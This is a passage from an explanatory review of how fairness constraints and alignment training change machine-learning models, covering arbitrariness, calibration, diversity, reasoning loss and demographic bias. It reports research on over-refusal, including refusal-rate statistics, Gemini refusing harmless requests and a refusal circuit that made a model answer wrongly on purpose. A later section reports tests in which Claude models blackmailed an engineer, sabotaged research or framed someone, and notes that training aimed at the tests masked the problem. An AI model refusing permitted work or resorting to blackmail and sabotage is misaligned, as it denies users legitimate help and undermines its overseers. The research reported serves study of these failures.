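which ranges from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. A value of 0.7 means that roughly 18% of the models disagree with the rest. With a common type of model called a random forest, about half of the defendants were below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction was essentially a coin toss.

In the COMPAS data, this arbitrariness was about the same for each racial group, but it can differ between groups. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that in a set of face images, Asian people were twice as likely as people in any other racial group to have low self-consistency. In a test of software that detects toxic comments, the choice of model could change the verdict on 68% of comments that mentioned Muslims.

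Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that a fairness constraint often increases the disagreement between models, even though it leaves fewer rules to choose from. They trained ten models to predict the performance of American high school students, changing only the random numbers that started the training. The models mostly agreed. After they applied a fairness method to each model, the predictions for about half the students were still consistent, but those for 20% were comparable to a coin toss. All the constrained models had similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, so the usual reports would not have revealed the problem.

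The same thing happened with Brazilian college entrance exams. Fairness methods cut the average gap in error rates from 28 points to 4 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%, but two of them made the scores of half the students much more variable. The strictness of the constraint made little difference. Another method produced models that agreed on 90% of students, so the increase in arbitrariness isn't inevitable.

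The loan example helps explain how a constraint can have this effect. Without a constraint, one rule is best, but under demographic parity, any common approval rate from 40% to 60% gives the same 680 wrong decisions. At 60%, the lender approves everyone in B with a score of 0.4, while at 40% it approves only a third of them. The two rules are equally accurate and equally fair by this definition, so a developer has no reason to prefer either, but the choice decides whether 200 people in each group get a loan. Long and colleagues construct a similar case in which the best cutoff breaks a fairness limit and two others, one higher and one lower, tie as the best permitted.

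### Averaging and abstaining

The simplest remedy is to train many models and average their scores. Long and colleagues prove that if two developers each average m models from the same training process, the probability that their scores for a person differ by ν or more is at most

4 × e^(−ν²m/2)

This guarantee is weak for small numbers of models. Each developer would need almost 900 models to be 95% sure that the two scores are within 0.1 of each other. In the experiments, averaging 17 models for the American students and 30 for the Brazilian students was enough to bring the variation back to its level before the fairness methods were applied. The averages also stayed within the fairness limits, although Long and colleagues can't guarantee this in general.

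*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that averaging the predictions of several neural networks on image tasks sometimes increased unfairness between groups. Adjusting the decision cutoffs afterwards removed much of this unfairness and kept the accuracy gained from averaging.

If the models are evenly split about someone, a majority vote is still arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when self-consistency is below 0.75 and leave the decision to some other process. On census income data, almost 40% of the predictions it withheld would have been wrong. The predictions it did make had an error rate of 8%, compared with 17% for a typical single model. But for COMPAS, the method would have withheld almost half of the random forests' predictions.

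Cooper and colleagues also claim that most standard datasets are close to fair once one accounts for arbitrariness, even before applying any fairness method. With one type of model on COMPAS, for example, false positive rates for white and non-white defendants differed by only 2 or 3 percentage points. They are right that researchers who compare a handful of models can mistake random variation for unfairness. But the result doesn't rebut ProPublica, which examined the commercial COMPAS scores rather than newly trained models. Averaging also can't remove the kind of disparity in the loan example, where the scores are exact and every well-trained model would agree, but the false positive rates are still 50% and 16.7%.

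The paper's results also show why the gap in false negative rates between groups is a poor summary. On New York mortgage data, the simpler version of the method reduced the false negative rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for others. The gap grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points, even though both groups had far fewer errors among the predictions the method made.

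Other tests of abstaining are less encouraging about fairness. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, found that abstaining lowers the error rate but doesn't make outcomes more balanced between groups. Methods that never abstained did best on five of its six fairness measures. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups and send more people from the under-represented ones through a separate process.

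Abstaining can widen the gaps between groups even when the model is equally uncertain about both. Suppose the lender refers everyone with a score of 0.4 or 0.6 to a loan officer, which is 500 people in each group. Accuracy for the remaining 1,000 applicants rises from 70% to 80% in both groups. But the lender now approves 400 of the 500 people left in A and 100 of the 500 left in B, so the gap in approval rates grows from 40 points to 60. The gaps in true and false positive rates each grow from 33 points to 44. The gaps across all applicants depend on the loan officer's decisions.

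Models may also disagree less than the worst cases suggest. In theory, ten models that are each wrong about a different 10% of people could disagree about everybody. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The study found many similarly accurate models, which agreed with one another much more than the theoretical minimum. Some were also more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller differences in error rates between groups, so having many models to choose from can help.

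When their models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk rating. They prefer this to averaging, which makes a rating harder to explain, and to drawing lots, which the people affected often dislike. Their rule gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but it will miss at least as many future reoffenders as any single model would. An outside audit had already found that RisCanvi misses many reoffenders.

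## What do ethical limits do to the answers of a language model?

Developers impose many of the ethical limits on language models through preference training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model to score answers. The same training teaches style and helpfulness, so it is hard to tell how the ethical limits affect the answers.

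A developer can also start from written principles. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed a method for this called constitutional AI. A model without safety training first answers a risky question. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. A model with the principles in its instructions then criticises the answer and rewrites it, in this case as a refusal. The question and the rewritten answer become training data.

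Instructions and filters do not change the trained model. An instruction, such as a rule against giving medical advice, comes before the user's message and affects the model's probabilities just as the rest of the text does. A filter is a separate program that blocks some questions before they reach the model or some answers before they reach the user.

### What preference training does to the probabilities

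Let p(y) be the original probability of answer y to some question, q(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. The standard aim is to

maximise (average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of q(y) × log[q(y)/p(y)]. It is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its original probabilities. *EXACT* (2026) derives the solution, the exponential tilt mentioned earlier, and credits it to Rafailov and colleagues (2023):

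q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is q = q*. Physicists call q* the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

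Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a neighbour's barking dog, and the model has three possible answers.

| | Talk to the neighbour | Buy earplugs | Drug the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 2 for drugging the dog, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Reward of 1 for talking to the neighbour, β = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty multiplies 0.20 by exp(−2), or 0.135, which leaves 0.027. Dividing everything by the new total of 0.827 gives the middle row. As in the earlier example, the other two answers keep their ratio. The reward in the bottom row has a larger effect than the penalty, although it looks smaller, because dividing it by a β of 0.25 turns it into a factor of exp(4), or about 55. The probability of earplugs falls close to zero, even though nobody objected to them.

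Barring an answer is therefore different from narrowing the range of answers. Originally, two people who asked about the dog would get the same answer 38% of the time. The penalty raises this to 50%, and the reward to 96%.

Even with the penalty, about one user in thirty would still be told to drug the dog. No finite penalty brings a probability to zero, which is one reason to add a filter. A filter that replaced this answer with a refusal would leave the other two at 0.50 and 0.30. All of this describes the ideal solution, which real training only approximates, using an imperfect reward model.

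### Do the answers become less varied?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They gave 100 of these requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

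These figures are less alarming than they look. For reference, Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter reference, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, simply because the answers addressed the same question in a similar style. The pairs behind Jiang and colleagues' figures exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Of 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river, but neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people might also have chosen a river.

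Ethical limits probably don't explain why so many answers compare time to a river, since the metaphor breaks no moral rule. A better candidate is typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found this bias in 2025: people who compare answers tend to favour the one to which the original model gave a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. If the reward includes a term α × log p(y), training raises every original probability to the power 1 + α/β before rescaling. With α equal to β, the three answers about the dog go from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, even though no one has made a moral judgement. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the bias more exactly.

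The formula also suggests that the model can still give unusual answers, though with lower probability, and that a different request might bring them out. Zhang and colleagues proposed a technique for doing this called verbalized sampling. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may not add much. In tests on simple questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied.

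Developers can also change the training itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that deliberately keep good but rare answers in the preference data. Not every kind of tuning narrows a model's range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on example answers, without a reward, can leave a model's answers less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

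### What happens to calibration?

Suppose the three answers in the table were for a factual question, and each was right as often as its original probability implied. After the reward in the bottom row, the model would give its most probable answer a probability of 0.98, though that answer would still be right only half the time. The reward would make the model's calibration much worse without changing its accuracy.

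OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a loss of calibration after this kind of training. More recently, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to compare six openly available models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They sorted the answer options into ten bands by the probability the model gave them. The calibration error was the weighted average, across the bands, of the gap between that probability and the share of options that were correct.

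| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
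| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the calibration loss came from the training, and a little came from the chat format. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident on average in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore recovers some of the lost calibration without retraining.

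None of this isolates the effect of ethical limits, because the training covered every kind of conversation. Researchers mostly point to rewards for sounding sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which gives developers who want high scores a reason to train models to guess.

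### Withheld answers and refused requests

Changing only the moral setting of a question shows the effect of ethical content more clearly. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

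The model still had the information. Goel and colleagues traced the errors to a pattern of network activity associated with refusal, which reduced the weight on the correct option. When they suppressed this pattern, accuracy returned to 93%. They present this as early work on an older model, but it is a clear case of an ethical limit making answers wrong. A user who sees only the letter A or B can't tell that this has happened.

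Users can at least see an open refusal. The formula treats a refusal as one more answer with its own reward. If a refusal starts with a probability of 1% and the reward model scores it 5 above every other answer, its probability rises to 60% with β = 1. This is the intended result when a user asks for help making a weapon, but it also happens when the reward model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one.

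How often current models refuse safe requests depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results from August 2026 for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of requests in XSTest, an older collection of safe requests that sound unsafe, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a harder collection.

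Jordan also separates refusals by the model from blocks by filters on its input or output. On a third collection, OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not change the filter, so most of these requests would still be blocked.

One remedy for refusals that come from the model itself is to change the reward on harmless requests. For these requests, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a score for how helpful the answer is with a score from a second language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal. This method requires the developer to sort harmless requests from harmful ones beforehand, and people disagree about the borderline cases.

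### Does ethical training weaken reasoning?

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found large losses in models trained to reason at length before answering. They trained three such models, all built on the same base model, using 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One version of the training data had short refusals after a brief, fixed piece of reasoning, and the other had answers with long reasoning written by another model. The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

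| Model | Training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | none | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | short refusals | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| | long reasoning | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | none | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | short refusals | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| | long reasoning | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | none | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | short refusals | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| | long reasoning | 41.4% | 30.5% |

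Huang and colleagues also tested s1.1-32B on two sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after training on short refusals, and to 56.3% after training on long reasoning. The 32.5% is lower than the 40.8% its base model scored before being trained to reason.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, but their results suggest that the form of the training data matters at least as much as its moral content. Training on a thousand examples that all reach an answer after the same few words of reasoning also teaches a model to stop thinking early, whatever the subject. LIMO32B lost 8 points of accuracy after training on the examples with long reasoning but became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain that loss. DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point after training on the same data, and Huang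 and colleagues suspect this is because a related DeepSeek model had written the reasoning. Training the same models on a thousand equally short answers about an unrelated subject, such as cookery, would help show how much accuracy they lose because of the short format.

Later work tries to eliminate the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parts of the network most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training questions of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass automatic checks. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance below the original model, so the tax is zero if the trained model reasons as well as the original.

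*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) said that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and that a slight loss remained even after the known remedies. "Inevitably" now looks too strong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", while Chen and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that the methods largely preserved capabilities.

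### Does the training carry over to new situations?

The formula gives the best probabilities for each question separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on some questions changes its answers to others, and the formula doesn't predict how.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put older Claude models in charge of an invented task and gave them a chance to succeed by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

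They then achieved the same result with very different conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This took 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% if Claude didn't finish by rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

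Direct training on test-like scenarios can also hide a problem without fixing it. It lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests but not in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

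The moral principles a developer chooses also affect how well training on one topic carries over to others. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on constitutions based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), Kant's ethics of duty, virtue ethics and obedience to humans. With each constitution, training on 500 examples about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts, made the model safer on many other topics. But the constitution that worked best when training covered all topics was not always the one that carried over best from a single topic. The researchers suggest that a moral outlook carries over better if it was common in the model's original training text. It is not known whether this holds for models many times larger.

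A developer can avoid some of the problem by supplying principles when the model is in use. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles are in their instructions, including ones absent from training. Judges preferred the trained models' answers to those of models that were only prompted to reflect on the principles in 67% to 87% of comparisons. The trained models also did better in finance and medicine, which the training hadn't covered.

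Chen and colleagues found that their fixes worked on a test they had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these fixes addressed well-defined failures with public benchmarks, and developers want a model's whole character to carry over. In the most recent assessment from inside Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already found an example in a test about sabotaging cancer research, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

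## What does fairness tuning do to language and image models?

Fairness tuning is training or instructing a generative model to treat or depict social groups in a chosen way. It went badly wrong with Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks of Google launching a feature for generating pictures of people, users were complaining about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini apparently refused to show white people. Google switched the feature off. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

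In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults for the failures. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, since users worldwide might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning made no exception for requests that determine who should appear, such as one for a particular army in a particular war. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

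Gemini's inaccurate pictures and its refusals needed different fixes. A weaker push for variety would have reduced the number of inaccurate pictures, but Gemini would have refused just as often. If Google had made the model less cautious and changed nothing else, it would have answered more requests, some of them with inaccurate pictures.

### What mix of faces is right?

A picture of German soldiers in 1943 can be historically wrong, but it is harder to say what would make a picture of "a nurse" wrong, because the request doesn't mention sex, race or country. The developer still has to choose a target for such prompts, even though they leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, as Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*.

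Suppose 90% of a country's nurses are women, and women appear in 95% of the photographs of nurses in the training data. An image generator could show women 90% of the time to match the country's workforce, 50% of the time to represent the sexes equally, or 95% of the time to match its training data.

Matching current statistics suits a user who wants to illustrate what nursing is like now. But the developer must decide which country's statistics to use, and Gemini's users were in many countries. Matching the statistics also doesn't show most users a range of people. If 90% of nurses are women and a user gets four pictures, the chance that all four show women is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

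Equal shares provide more variety and don't repeat the effects of past exclusion, but they give a false idea of who nurses are. The shares also depend on how the developer divides people up. With five racial categories, each gets 20% of the pictures. If the developer splits one category in two, each of the six gets about 17%.

A developer who matches the training data leaves the choice of mix to the photographers, advertisers and website owners who produced the data. Further training may then change that mix. If people's preference for typical answers squares the original probabilities, as in the earlier example of the barking dog, the share of women rises from 95% to 99.7%.

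None of these targets is correct for every purpose, so it is often best to let the user choose. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify the doctor's sex. An image generator could similarly show different versions or prompt the user to say what the picture is for.

### What do later image models show?

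Later generators don't follow any of these targets consistently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with prompts meant to counter stereotypes, using ten pictures for each occupation and prompt. In Google's Imagen 4.0, the second prompt replaced one narrow range of people with another. With the ordinary prompt, every chief executive was white and half were women. With the second, none were white and 90% were women. Software engineers went from all white and all male to 10% white and 90% female. Ten pictures are too few for precise percentages, but a change from all white to none white is unlikely to be due to chance.

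In a small test reported in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), 80% of the programmers generated by OpenAI's GPT-image-1 were men. The figure was 97% to 100% for several versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. Every model showed all construction workers as men. Men made up 35% of GPT-image-1's nurses, which is closer to half than to their actual share of the profession in most countries, but the oldest Stable Diffusion version tested produced the same percentage. With only 20 pictures per occupation, GPT-image-1's results had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

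Image models can also portray groups differently, which counting how often each group appears does not measure. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) made 51,300 faces with 27 generators, including the recent GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Their prompts specified a racial, ethnic or national group but never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with software trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. In every generator, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on average than those from prompts for Black people on both main measures.

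The software might itself favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied it to photographs of real people. The gap in those photographs was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 among generated faces. The software's scores match human ratings only moderately well, but bias in the software alone wouldn't explain why the gap is so much larger in the generated pictures. Generating the same number of pictures for every group might not reduce this gap.

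### When should a model distinguish between groups?

Text models can make the same kind of mistake as Gemini's image generator. Wang and colleagues report that Claude said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Common fairness tests would not detect these mistakes, because 32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave better scores to models that treated every group alike.

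They therefore built a test of difference awareness, which is the ability to distinguish between groups when there is a good reason to. It has 16,000 questions in eight equal parts, and the right answer depends on the group in half of the questions. One question is which item a clothing store that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

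For each part, let a be the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions where the groups differ. Let f be the number of times the model draws a distinction in the other 1,000, where it shouldn't. The two scores are

difference awareness = a / 1,000

contextual awareness = a / (a + f)

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions between groups and 200 unjustified ones scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness, which is the share of its distinctions that are correct. A model that always says the groups are the same scores 0 for difference awareness, however well it does on older fairness tests. Random guessing scores about a third on both measures.

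Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the study's new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added four common debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, to the questions for three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but also led to more unjustified distinctions.

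A lower score doesn't always mean that a model became less accurate, because four of the eight parts depend on values. One of these asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from a particular group, and people who oppose affirmative action would reject the answer marked as correct. The other four parts test facts, such as the law or a country's religious makeup. The debiasing prompts had much larger effects on the questions about values, but the smaller drop on factual questions is better evidence of harm because it shows that the prompts made models less accurate.

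### Can alignment increase bias?

In *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), training a model to avoid bias appears to have made one kind of bias worse. Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. They used 9,232 prompts in matched pairs, each with an explicit and an implicit version. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet", while the implicit version asked it to match the words. The other words concerned guilt, weapons and unpleasant things.

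| Type of prompt | Before alignment | After alignment | Result without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the association | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours, and that its training against racism therefore had no effect. They tested this on a smaller version, Llama 3 8B. They recorded its activations (the numbers inside the network) at "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts, then inserted these into a new prompt to ask the model whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned model leaned towards colour, almost exactly as it did when the prompts explicitly mentioned colours, while the original model leaned slightly towards race.

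Strengthening the small aligned model's representation of race reduced its implicit bias. When Sun and colleagues replaced its activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race lowered it to about 42%. Training only the early layers worked as well as training all of them and did less damage to the model's ability to follow instructions.

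The results are strong evidence that alignment changed how the model interpreted ambiguous words, but weaker evidence that it increased racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, but a model that interprets "black" as a colour may only be repeating associations between darkness and danger. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model made the biased match 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

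### What happens when only the name changes?

Decision tests avoid this ambiguity by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the person's demographic details. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did this for 70 kinds of decision, from granting a loan to approving an adoption. They varied age, sex and race to produce 9,450 questions for Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, and measured the probability it gave to "yes".

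The model favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races over a 60-year-old white man. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. The racial effects were smaller when only a name indicated the person's race, and for Black people the effect was then too small to distinguish from chance. Tamkin and colleagues did not know the cause, but guessed that the people who rated answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or that the model may have overgeneralised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism.

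Most of the difference disappeared when the prompt included a sentence stating that considering protected characteristics was illegal. The average gap shrank to the equivalent of about a 54% chance of "yes" versus a 50% chance. The model's decisions otherwise stayed very similar.

Instructions not to discriminate are much less reliable in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were simple. When the prompts also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and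 women over men.

When given details about Meta as the employer, for example, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gaps in that setting, but they returned when the employer was highly selective.

An employer who read the model's written reasoning also wouldn't have found signs of the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

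Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the activations of openly available models. They averaged a model's activations for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people, and used the difference (after rescaling) to find a direction u of length 1 that separates them. If v is the activation for a new text and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, the edit is

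v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The edit sets every applicant's position along u to the same value, v′·u = b, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a broad general-knowledge exam.

This is a form of blinding inside the model, and it avoids one weakness of deleting names from résumés, which is that other clues to race remain. Models also favoured applicants who listed an alumni group at a historically Black college. The edit reduced that gap too, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other texts. However, an employer with only online access to a commercial model can't edit its activations.

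Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening a model's representation of race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by weakening models' representation of race. The results are compatible because the models had different problems. In the word tests, the model failed to apply its training because it didn't represent race, while in the hiring tests, race affected decisions it shouldn't have. A model edited for hiring would probably do badly on Wang and colleagues' legal questions, where the right answer depends on the group.

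### Which way do recent models lean?

The direction of hiring bias in language models seems to have changed since 2023. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. They made similar comparisons between men and women for 13 of the models. The table shows some of the gaps in the models' callback rates, in percentage points.

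| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by slightly more than the 1.6 points found among American employers in a large field experiment. Every later model either favoured Black applicants or had no clear racial gap. The largest gap in favour of Black applicants was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex.

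Gao and colleagues think developers' alignment training first reversed the bias and then, as that training improved, removed it. This is plausible, but one old model is weak evidence of a trend, and newer models also differ in their data and size. Many of the models were small versions rather than the developers' best. The prompts were also short and did not describe the company's culture, so a model with no gap here could still show one in the conditions Karvonen and Marks tested.

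The direction of the bias also depends on what the model is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model given identical résumés was more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert.

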